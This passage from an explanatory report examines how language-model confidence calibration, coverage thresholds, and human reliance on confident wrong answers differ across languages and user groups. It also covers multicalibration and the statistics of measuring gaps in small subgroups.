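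Grimbly sorted the questions into ten levels of English difficulty, computed the AUROC for English and for the African languages within each level, and averaged the differences. Between 54% and 91% of the AUROC gap remained, depending on the measure of difficulty and the weights. The study can't determine how much of the problem comes from weaker confidence, because a question that is easy in English may not be easy in Wolof. On the four easiest levels, accuracy in the African languages was still about 50 points lower than in English. The gap in AUROC was also largest where the gap in accuracy was largest.

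A Yoruba speaker deciding whether to rely on one of these models needs to know the full gap, whatever its cause. A developer also needs to know the cause. If the questions are harder for the model in Yoruba, the remedy is to improve the model's Yoruba, which may also improve its confidence. Machine-translating the questions into English partly tests this, and it closed about a quarter of the gap at equal English difficulty.

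Larger models did not close the gap between English and the African languages. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages, and the gap in AUROC was wider at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. Grimbly did not test the largest commercial models, which may do much better. All the questions were multiple choice and translated from English, so the results may differ for questions people write in their own languages.

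### When a medical question mentions identity

Confidence can also change when the language stays the same but the question mentions a person's identity. *Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, April 2026) tested nine models on 2,364 questions from a US medical licensing exam, adding a sentence to each case such as "The patient identifies as homosexual" or "The patient is Muslim". These sentences describe the patient, who may not be the person asking, so the study measures the reliability of answers about a group, which could differ from the reliability of answers to users from that group.

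They asked each question ten times and measured how much the answers varied. A model that chose the same option every time scored 100% confidence, and one that spread its choices evenly over all four options scored 0%. Changes in these scores are informative, but a score is not the probability that an answer is right, since even a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

The "homosexual" cue lowered accuracy in all nine models, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. The "heterosexual" cue also lowered accuracy in eight models, usually by less. Some of the effect may therefore come from adding any sentence about sexual orientation, so the difference between the two cues is a better estimate of unequal treatment. The table gives changes in percentage points, except for the Brier score, which is shown as a relative change.

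| Model and type of question | Accuracy without a cue | Accuracy, "heterosexual" | Accuracy, "homosexual" | Confidence, "homosexual" | Brier score, "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, multiple choice | 89.21% | −0.80 | −1.35 | −1.27 | +6.0% |
| GPT-5.1, open-ended | 69.25% | −0.64 | −3.81 | −2.29 | +5.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, multiple choice | 78.43% | −1.40 | −3.05 | −0.13 | +10.8% |
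| OpenBioLLM-70B, multiple choice | 77.44% | −2.65 | −7.21 | −5.49 | +32.0% |

GPT-4.1-mini comes closest to showing equal confidence but unequal accuracy. Its accuracy fell by three points when the patient was gay, while its confidence hardly changed.

GPT-5.1 was the most accurate model in the study, though OpenAI has since superseded it. Its higher Brier score probably reflects extra mistakes more than misplaced confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, its confidence fell almost exactly as much as its accuracy, its ECE rose by only 0.01 points from 5.53, and its AUROC did not fall. These figures don't support Testoni and Calixto's description of the higher Brier score as a loss of calibration.

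The open-ended result is more worrying because people usually ask assistants questions without answer options. On these questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by nearly four points, and its confidence fell by less. In one case, a patient with liver cirrhosis had kidney failure, which the model correctly attributed to the liver disease. With the cue added, it attributed the failure to a kidney disease caused by HIV, which nothing in the case supported, and its confidence remained high.

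Religious cues had smaller and less consistent effects. Combining the cues sometimes caused a larger loss than either cue alone. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B lost 2.4 points for a gay patient, 1.1 for a Catholic patient and 5.6 for a gay Catholic patient. OpenBioLLM-70B, however, lost less for a gay Catholic patient (5.1 points) than for a gay patient with no stated religion (7.2).

A gay patient may have a different statistical risk of some illnesses, so changing the answer is sometimes reasonable. But the added sentence was not supposed to change the correct answer to these exam questions, so the drop in accuracy is a real problem. A language model marked the open-ended answers, and it agreed with a clinician on 89% of the answers they both marked. Errors at that rate could affect a four-point difference if the cue also influences how the model marks.

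### One confidence threshold for everyone

Many products use a confidence figure internally without showing it to users. A customer-service system might handle a request automatically if its confidence is at least 90% and pass the rest to a person. The threshold's effect on a group depends on whether the confidence is calibrated for that group.

If an assistant's confidence doesn't match its accuracy for a group, that group can get more wrong answers, even when the assistant withholds answers below a confidence threshold. Suppose every answer has 80% confidence, but 12% of answers are wrong in group A and 52% in group B. A threshold of 75% lets every answer through, including the wrong ones. A threshold of 85% blocks every answer, including the 88% of group A's answers that were right. Because every answer has the same confidence, no single threshold can protect group B without also withholding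 every answer from group A.

If confidence is calibrated for each group, lower coverage can still harm one of them. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in both English and Swahili. Half of its English answers have 95% confidence and half have 65%, while all of its Swahili answers have 80%. Its accuracy is 80% and its ECE is zero in both languages, but a 90% confidence threshold lets through half of the English answers and none of the Swahili ones.

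Something like this happens in commercial products. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 test of three services that choose from a fixed list of options and return a probability for each option. The services received 1,000 everyday requests, such as setting an alarm or playing music, in each of 51 languages and had to identify what the user wanted. The confidence threshold was 90%.

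| | GPT-6 Luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled automatically, English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Handled automatically, Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Handled automatically, Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| Errors among handled requests, English | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Errors among handled requests, worst language | 8.1% | 7.0% | 8.2% |

GPT-6 Luna understood "hey siri what's the time" correctly in English, Swahili and Javanese. Its confidence was 98% in English, 52% in Swahili and 30% in Javanese, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic response. Among requests that a service understood in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold for an automatic response 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average. Speakers of other languages would mostly have avoided wrong answers but would have waited for a person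 more often.

For GPT-6 Luna, no language's expected calibration error (ECE) differed from English by more than 1.8 points, but coverage differed by up to 32 points. This difference in coverage could have been left out of a report on calibration entirely, so Yao and colleagues recommend publishing the coverage for each language at the threshold the product uses.

The services made more mistakes in most languages other than English, so lower coverage in those languages is partly reasonable. But when the researchers adjusted every language to the same 75% accuracy, coverage was still 7 to 9 points higher in English. Translation might also have explained the gap, since the requests were originally in English. To check, the researchers took 622 requests that speakers of 16 African languages had written themselves and compared them with human translations into English. The English versions still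 passed more often, by 25 to 33 points among requests understood in both languages.

The error rate among answers that pass a confidence threshold can also differ between groups of users. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-6 Luna's error rate above the same threshold reached 29% in Urdu.

Setting a separate threshold for each language can make error rates more equal, but it doesn't increase the number of answers a model can identify as reliable. When Yao and colleagues chose thresholds to keep errors at 5%, English coverage still exceeded the average of the other languages by 17 to 19 points. Translating every request into English before sending it to the service worked better. At the 90% threshold, the gap on requests understood in both languages fell to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. With separate thresholds aimed at 5% errors, English still led by 7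 to 14 points after translation.

### Multicalibration

A developer could recalibrate confidence separately for each language, as Grimbly did. This becomes difficult when groups overlap. Samuel is a second-language speaker, but he may also be over 65 and have left school early, and a correction for one of these groups changes the figures for the others. Checking only broad groups isn't enough either. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a group where the true probability is 100% for half the members and 0% for the other half. A prediction of 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole, but it is off by 50 percentage points for every member.

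Their solution, multicalibration, requires predictions to be approximately calibrated for every group on a list, including groups that overlap. Applied to an assistant's confidence, the algorithm works like this:

1. Collect answers that someone has marked right or wrong, and record which groups each belongs to.
2. Divide the answers into cells by group and confidence level, such as "second-language speakers, 70% to 80% confidence".
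3. In every cell with enough answers, compare average confidence with the share that are correct.
4. If they differ by more than a chosen tolerance, shift the confidence of every answer in that cell by the difference.
5. Check all the cells again, because the shift has also changed the figures for overlapping groups. Stop when no cell needs a correction.

In the example with groups A and B, the algorithm raises group A's confidence from 80% to 88% and lowers group B's to 48%. The Brier score improves from 0.16 to about 0.134.

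Corrections can undo each other, but the process must end. If the average confidence in a cell of n answers is off by δ, shifting each answer's confidence by δ to correct it reduces the sum of squared errors by nδ². The algorithm ignores small cells and small errors, so every correction reduces the sum by at least a minimum amount. The sum can't go below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. The same argument explains why multicalibration doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy for fairness. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the algorithm can start from any predictions and end with squared error that is lower or at most slightly higher.

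The amount of data needed is a bigger obstacle. In one analysis, the number of labeled examples guaranteed to be enough grows very slowly with the number of groups but much faster as the tolerance shrinks. Halving the tolerance multiplies the number by about 45.

In 2024, Detommaso and colleagues at Amazon and the University of Pennsylvania applied the method to language models, using groups of questions rather than users. They either grouped similar questions automatically or had a model label each question, for example by whether it was about mathematics. They tested four models that are old and small by today's standards, including Mistral 7B, on six sets of questions.

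Before any correction, the typical calibration error on law questions was about 36 percentage points. The original algorithm reduced it only to about 21 because it overfitted, correcting chance patterns in cells with few answers. An improved version used larger cells and stopped when its corrections no longer helped on separate data. It reduced the error to about 9 points. A simple recalibration that ignored groups did almost as well, reducing the error to about 10, so most of the benefit here came from fixing overconfidence that affected every kind of question. Multicalibration should have a larger advantage when groups need corrections in opposite directions, as groups A and B do.

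Detommaso and colleagues note that the groups could also be based on information about the user, though they did not try this in their experiments. The system would need access to a user's groups when it answers. It can usually detect the language of a question, but it may have no acceptable way to get a user's age or schooling.

### What corrected confidence leaves unchanged

Multicalibration changes the confidence attached to an answer but not the answer itself. Group B still gets wrong answers 52% of the time. Its members now see an accurate confidence of 48% beside each answer, which could prevent harm if they notice it and act on it, but those who get a wrong answer still don't have the right dose.

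The correction doesn't show group B's users which answers to doubt, because all their answers have the same 48% confidence. The AUROC within each group is still 0.5. For all users together, it rises from 0.5 to 0.70, only because group A's answers now have higher confidence than group B's and are more often right. A developer who looked only at the overall AUROC would think confidence had become better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, though it hadn't improved within any group.

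The guarantee covers only the groups on the list and only questions like those in the marked data, so a new model or a new kind of user may require new data. If the people who marked the answers were less accurate for one group, the algorithm will reproduce their mistakes. Small groups may have too few marked answers for any correction.

Calibration can conflict with another reasonable idea of fairness, that correct answers should get the same confidence in every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecast that gives one city an 80% chance of rain every day and another city 20%. Over ten days, it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated for both. But on days that turned out dry, the forecast had given the first city an 80% chance of rain and the second only 20%, and the first city's mayor might complain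 that this drove tourists away. The researchers reply that nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry, so the difference isn't evidence of discrimination.

The reply is convincing for weather a year ahead but less so for an AI assistant. When GPT-6 Luna assigns only 30% confidence to a correct reading of a Javanese request, the uncertainty comes from the model, since any Javanese speaker knows what the request means. Lower confidence is warranted as long as the model understands Javanese poorly, and raising it without improving the model would let more mistakes through. The only way to give Javanese speakers both equal confidence and equal accuracy is to improve the model's Javanese or translate their requests well enough that it doesn't need to improve.

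## Who acts on a confident wrong answer?

A wrong dose harms a child only if a parent gives it, and Anna, who checks the leaflet, would probably catch the mistake. The harm to a group therefore depends on how often its members get wrong answers and how often they accept them:

accepted errors = error rate × share of wrong answers accepted.

Suppose an assistant gives group A wrong answers 10% of the time, and the group accepts half of them. Accepted errors make up 5% of all the answers it receives. Group B gets wrong answers 20% of the time and accepts 80% of them, so its rate of accepted errors is 16%. B's error rate is twice A's, but its rate of accepted errors is 3.2 times as high, because B is also 1.6 times as likely to accept a wrong answer. Even if both groups had an error rate of 10%, the rate of accepted errors would be 5% for A and 8% for B.

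The acceptance rate in this formula covers wrong answers only. A user who accepts 80% of all answers could still reject most of the wrong ones if there are signs that those answers are wrong.

### What readers can tell from the text

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured perceived confidence, which is how likely a reader thinks an answer is to be right. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with explanations from one of three models and estimated the chance that each answer was correct, without seeing the model's internal confidence. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right.

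The table compares the readers' estimates with the models' own confidence, using the measures from the previous section. Lower calibration error (ECE) and higher AUROC are better, and an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The "matched wording" columns come from a second experiment, explained below.

| Model and questions | ECE, model | ECE, readers | ECE, readers with matched wording | AUROC, model | AUROC, readers | AUROC, readers with matched wording |
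|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 10.4 points | 26.4 | 15.0 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 (Google), multiple choice | 15.4 points | 29.1 | 22.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 14.1 points | 16.5 | 11.1 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The calibration gap, the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's, was 16 points for GPT-3.5, 14 for PaLM 2 and 2 for GPT-4o mini. On the multiple-choice questions, it arose mainly because readers overestimated the answers' accuracy. The discrimination gap, the difference in AUROC, was between 0.14 and 0.19. It was largest for GPT-4o mini, which had the smallest calibration gap, so readers can estimate fairly accurately how often a model is right and still not know which answers to doubt.

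In the second experiment, another 179 people read explanations of different lengths. Long ones, typically 64 to 115 words, made readers more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words, which made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, so the extra text did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

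The explanations also ranged in confidence from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and readers adjusted their estimates accordingly. To estimate the benefit of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The table shows that both gaps narrowed. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the cutoffs between "sure" and "not sure". Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, GPT-3.5's readers improved less, to an ECE of 20.3 points and an AUROC of 0.65.

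Knowing which answers to doubt did not lead people to better ones. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording did not improve their accuracy because they knew too little about the subjects to correct the model and had no other source to consult. Outside the study, a parent who reads "I am not sure" can call a pharmacist. Such wording should therefore help most where people have a good alternative to the assistant.

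All the participants were native English speakers living in the US, so the study can't show whether second-language readers judge answers differently. It compared participants only by how much they thought they knew about a topic, and those who rated their knowledge highly were not clearly better at judging the answers.

The three models are now old, but Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current commercial models were still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, found that newer models were not always better calibrated. Wording matched to a model's confidence can only be as informative as that confidence. In the African languages that Grimbly tested, the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right, so such wording would help readers of those languages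 much less than it helps readers of English.

### The same hedge in English and Japanese

Readers also differ in how they interpret the same phrase. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models to answer 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. Raters sorted the phrases into strong ("I am 100% sure it is"), moderate ("It is most likely") and weak ("I think").

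GPT-4o was wrong in 18% of its strongly worded Mandarin answers and 11% of its strongly worded English ones. It also used strong wording more often in Mandarin (80% of answers) than in English (42%). So about 14% of all its Mandarin answers were both strongly worded and wrong, compared with about 5% of its English answers.

To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language. With each question came only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and the person chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Because the same people did the task in both languages, differences between people cannot explain the results. Multiplying the two rates for GPT-4o gives accepted errors as a share of strongly worded answers:

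| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Strongly worded answers that people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Accepted errors | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong slightly less often in Japanese than in French, but people relied on them much more in Japanese, so the rate of accepted errors was higher. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, the rate of accepted errors was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese. There is no such figure for Mandarin because the models hedged so rarely in it that the researchers left it out of the reliance test.

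GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers and only about 4% of its English ones. The extra hedging doesn't necessarily protect Japanese readers, because Japanese speakers routinely soften statements with phrases like "I think", so these phrases are weaker evidence of doubt in Japanese. Participants relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English.

This can cancel the benefit, as in the following invented example. Suppose an assistant hedges 5% of its English answers, and readers accept 30% of the hedged answers and 65% of the rest, or 63% overall. In Japanese, it hedges 60% of its answers, and readers accept 60% of the hedged answers and 80% of the rest, or 68% overall. Readers accept more of the Japanese answers even though the assistant hedges them twelve times as often.

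Hedges also have to appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, and the accuracy of the Llama models hardly varied with wording. If a reader had rejected every hedged answer from a Llama model, the remaining answers would have been wrong about as often as the rejected ones.

The table leaves out most of GPT-4o's Japanese mistakes. GPT-4o got about 23% of the Japanese questions wrong, but at most about 6% of its answers were both wrong and strongly worded. The other wrong answers were worded less strongly, and people will have accepted some of those too. The reliance test was also artificial, since participants never saw the answers themselves, and models rarely express certainty or doubt unless a prompt tells them to. Language was the only user trait compared. Every participant spoke at least two languages well, so people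 who know only Japanese may react differently.

### People who check and people who don't

In real use, people can check an answer elsewhere before accepting it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot's first answer was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

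Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on personal habit. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for every question, and 63 never did. People were about as likely to check when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

The researchers also measured each person's general trust in chatbots. People whose trust was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between people) had about 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right, and about 0.7 times the odds when it was wrong. Across all the questions the two effects canceled out, but only because the chatbot was wrong half the time. With an assistant that is wrong one time in 20, the same trust would usually help.

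The researchers measured chatbot literacy by asking people how familiar they were with terms such as "token" and "hallucination". Higher literacy raised people's odds of answering correctly by about half when the chatbot was wrong and made no clear difference when it was right. But feeling familiar with a question's topic made people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

The chatbot's tone may matter too. Half the participants used a warm version with emojis and friendly phrases, and their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high as the other participants'. But the evidence for this effect was modest, and warmth did not clearly reduce accuracy.

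Yazan and colleagues recorded age and education but left them out of their statistical models. Older participants had slightly lower chatbot literacy (a correlation of −0.20), so they may have been misled more often, but the study didn't test this. Many people dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may have been unusually comfortable with technology.

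Checking a chatbot's answer does not always work. Visiting more ordinary websites was not linked to greater accuracy, perhaps because people stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. People who seek a second opinion may therefore be more accurate to begin with.

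People appear to be misled less when they check the original source. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), 917 people in the US and the UK answered questions about short videos, some with help from Gemini 3 Flash. In the last round, one version of the assistant gave false answers. When people using it had not watched the relevant part of the video, their accuracy fell to about 20%, 29 to 32 percentage points lower than without an assistant. When they had watched it, their accuracy fell by only 5 to 9 points. Part of this difference may arise because careful people chose to watch. Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 whether the assistant was helpful, deceptive or absent, so people who had accepted false answers felt no less sure of them. The analysis adjusted for age, gender, education and politics, but it estimated a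 single effect of the false answers for everyone, so it can't show which groups the assistant misled most.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people who are repeatedly misled by an assistant stop relying on it only if they learn the correct answers. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with a language model, which always argued for the correct answer with some people and always for a wrong one with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one. People who enjoy effortful thinking were the hardest to persuade.

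This matters for any group whose members rarely learn that an answer was wrong. If Samuel's child recovers despite a double dose, Samuel has no reason to start checking the leaflet and may recommend the assistant to other parents.

### A direct comparison of two groups

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) is a rare study that measured over-reliance in two groups on the same tasks. Tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring, sometimes with a suggested label from an AI system. When the label was wrong, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong too, compared with 75.5% of the public's. The two groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the wrong labels appear to have misled the public more.

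If both groups got wrong suggestions 10% of the time, about 6.6% of the tutors' answers and 7.6% of the public's would be wrong answers given after a wrong suggestion. These figures slightly overstate how many errors came from accepting the AI's suggestion, since some people would have made the same mistake without it. Professional experience seems to have helped, but even the tutors answered wrongly about two thirds of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

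### Do confidence labels help?

An assistant can also show its confidence beside an answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested such indicators on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. In June 2025, each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it appeared with no indicator or with one of five, such as a "high confidence" label, a percentage or links to sources.

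Participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63, although the wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose five times too high. The confidence indicators had a similarly small effect, with answers marked as high confidence scoring 3.77 and those marked as low confidence scoring 3.62. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Trust fell most when the chatbot had been confidently wrong.

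The researchers also interviewed eight AI users, who disagreed about what a figure such as 85% meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer, which would make checking again seem pointless. If such misreadings are more common in some groups, the same label will protect those groups less.

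Warren and colleagues recorded age, gender, race and education but did not report whether the indicators worked differently for any group, though their sample was large enough to check, at least in the larger groups. The experiment also measured only what people thought of a screenshot, and someone about to take the drug might pay more attention to a warning.

### When distrust does the damage

Besides accepting errors, a group can reject correct answers and so lose the benefit of an accurate assistant. The table adds a suspicious group C to groups A and B and shows how often each group rejects correct answers, using invented rates.

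| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong answers that users accept | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Accepted errors, as a share of all answers | 5% | 16% | 1% |
| Correct answers that users reject | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Rejected correct answers, as a share of all answers | 9% | 8% | 45% |

Group C gets answers as accurate as group A's and accepts far fewer errors, but 45% of all the answers it gets are correct ones that it rejects. Per 100 answers, it accepts 4 fewer errors than A and rejects 36 more correct answers. This trade-off is worthwhile only if accepting an error is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a correct answer. That may be true of drug doses but probably isn't true of recipes. The harm from rejecting a correct answer also depends on what people do next, since someone who finds the same answer in a book has lost only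 a few minutes.

Real users sometimes reject correct answers. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during a quiz. In 46 of them, the student ignored a correct suggestion and gave a wrong answer, which was more common than following an incorrect suggestion. In another 66, the student followed correct guidance and still got the question wrong.

In the study by Yazan and colleagues, the strongest predictor of rejecting a correct answer was the belief that the question was too hard for the chatbot. People who believed this had much lower odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right, but higher odds when it was wrong. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found in a study of 249 people that those who overrated their own competence also tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

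Warnings can make this problem worse. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but led people to reject more correct answers. A general warning shown to everyone could therefore help group B but lead group C to reject some of the few correct answers it still accepts.

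## How can a gap be measured in a small group, or found in one nobody listed?

Suppose 25 second-language speakers like Samuel each ask an assistant one question, and 20 of them get a correct answer. The group's accuracy is 80%, but another 25 people might easily have scored 70% or 90%. The standard error measures this uncertainty. It is the typical distance between a result and the figure that unlimited data would give. For accuracy p on n independent answers, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives

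standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

95% margin of error = 1.96 × standard error.

The standard error here is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25), or 8 points, so the margin of error is about 16 points either way, from 64% to 96%. Because the number of answers is under the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many answers. With 100 answers the margin is about 8 points, and with 2,500 it is 1.6.

This formula works poorly for very small groups and for scores near 0% or 100%. If all 25 people had received correct answers, it would give a margin of zero, as if the assistant could never fail. The Wilson interval, a more accurate formula, gives 87% to 100% in that case, and 61% to 91% for 20 correct answers out of 25.

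### How many answers does a comparison need?

A gap between two groups is less certain than either group's score, because chance affects both scores. Before collecting data, researchers can work out a test's power, which is its probability of detecting a gap of a given size if that gap exists. They usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. The number of independent answers needed from each group is then

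n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. Telling 85% accuracy from 80% takes about 900 answers per group, and telling 85% from 75% takes about 250. With only 100 answers per group, a test would miss a real five-point gap about 85% of the time, so finding no significant gap would mean very little. Such tests are common. *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for these calculations, cites a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that standard language-processing tests are too small to detect many of the differences that papers report.

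### Answers from the same person

The formula also assumes that every answer adds new information. Samuel's second question adds less than a question from someone new, because he writes both in the same way and may run into the same problem twice. If each person contributes m answers, and the correlation between one person's answers is ρ, the number of answers must be multiplied by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

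With four answers per person and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.6, so the researcher needs 1,440 answers per group instead of 900, which takes 360 people. Asking each person more questions soon stops helping much. With 20 questions each, the study would still need 216 people per group, and no number of questions could bring that below 180. Seshadri and colleagues' comparison of countries had 40 people per country doing four tasks each. At the same correlation, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more.

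Treating repeated measurements from the same person as independent can change a study's conclusion. Herlihy and colleagues reanalyzed the speech recognition data from Koenecke and colleagues, which contained 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers. When they treated every snippet as independent, the combination of race and gender seemed to affect the error rate beyond the separate effects of each. After they averaged each speaker's error rates, the separate effects remained, but the evidence for an extra effect of the combination disappeared. Averaging by person is the simplest remedy. A regression with a separate term for each person also works, and *LearnLM* (2024), Google's evaluation of a tutoring model, used one because the same people had rated each system several times.

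### Answers to the same question

Answers to the same question also resemble each other, even when different people ask it or the researcher translates it. A question that is hard for a model in English is usually hard in Swahili too. Miller gives the example of MGSM, a test of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 answers as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points for an Anthropic model's overall score. Treating the ten versions of each problem as a cluster gave 1.62 points, almost twice as much. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence.

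According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluations of language models understate standard errors by 40% to 60%. If so, an interval labeled 95% would contain the true figure only about 57% to 76% of the time.

The resemblance between answers becomes an advantage when a researcher compares two versions of the same questions, such as English and Spanish. The researcher subtracts one score from the other for each question, which removes much of the variation in difficulty:

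variance of the gap = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

Miller derives this for two models that answer the same questions, but the algebra is the same for one model that answers two versions of each question. If the scores on the two versions have a correlation of 0.5, distinguishing 85% from 80% takes about 450 questions, each asked in both versions. That is 900 answers, compared with 1,800 for two separate sets of questions. This reduction isn't available when real users choose their own questions.

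Asking a model the same question several times also helps if its answers vary. One of Miller's examples compares two models on 198 questions. Taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Counting the answers as 1,980 separate questions would make the result look far too certain, so the researcher should average each question's ten answers first.

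Repeating the same questions can't show how a model would do on others. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates accuracy on a test's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. NIST, the US standards agency, explains in its summary of that work, *New Report*, that two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Likewise, a test of 100 voting questions might establish that an assistant did worse in Spanish on those 100, yet leave doubt about whether it does worse on voting questions in general. Claims about a group of users usually need accuracy on the wider set, which has a larger margin of error.

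### How fast groups shrink

Every added trait divides a group further. In Herlihy and colleagues' test set of 5,000 diabetes patients from US hospitals, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and only six were Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by race, age and gender produced 32 groups. Eight of these had fewer than ten patients, and almost half had fewer than 25.

With six patients and 80% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 32 points. A random sample would need about 750,000 patients to include 900 Hispanic women over 80. Evaluators often leave such small groups out or merge them into "other", which can hide the problems an intersectional analysis is meant to find. Recruiting more people from the group is the best solution, but it is slow and sometimes impossible. The alternative is to use information from related groups.

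### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues estimate each group's result partly from the results of groups that share its traits. They tested the method on a program that predicted which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. It works as follows for accuracy or any other measure:

1. Compute the measure separately for each of the 32 groups.
2. Estimate how noisy each result is. The method assumes that the variance is σ²/n for a group of n patients and estimates a single σ² from all the groups together, because six patients are too few to give a good estimate of their own.
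3. Describe each group by its traits, with one term for each race, age band and gender. Add a term for each exact combination, such as Hispanic women over 80, and for medical facts such as the average number of earlier hospital stays.
4. Fit a regression that predicts the 32 results from these terms, with more weight on results from larger groups and a penalty for every term it uses.
5. Choose the size of the penalty by repeatedly fitting the regression to nine tenths of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.
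6. Compute a confidence interval for each group.

The regression minimizes

Σ (1/σ_g²) × (predicted result for g − observed result for g)² + λ × Σ |θ_j|,

where σ_g² is the variance of group g's result, θ_j is the size of each term, and λ sets the penalty. If λ is zero, the regression simply reproduces the 32 separate results. If λ is very large, every group gets the same estimate.

Suppose the results for older people and for Hispanic people suggest 75% accuracy for Hispanic women over 80, but the program was right for only three of the six, or 50%. The regression could match the 50% by using a 25-point term for this exact combination, but a term that large carries a penalty. With only six patients, the penalty usually outweighs the improvement in fit, so the estimate stays near 75%. If the program had been right for half of 600 such patients, the improvement in fit would outweigh the penalty,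 and the estimate would move close to 50%.

The penalty biases the estimates to reduce noise, so the usual formulas give confidence intervals that are too narrow. Herlihy and colleagues instead use the penalized regression to choose the important terms, then fit a second regression that penalizes only the other terms, and repeat the process on resampled data.

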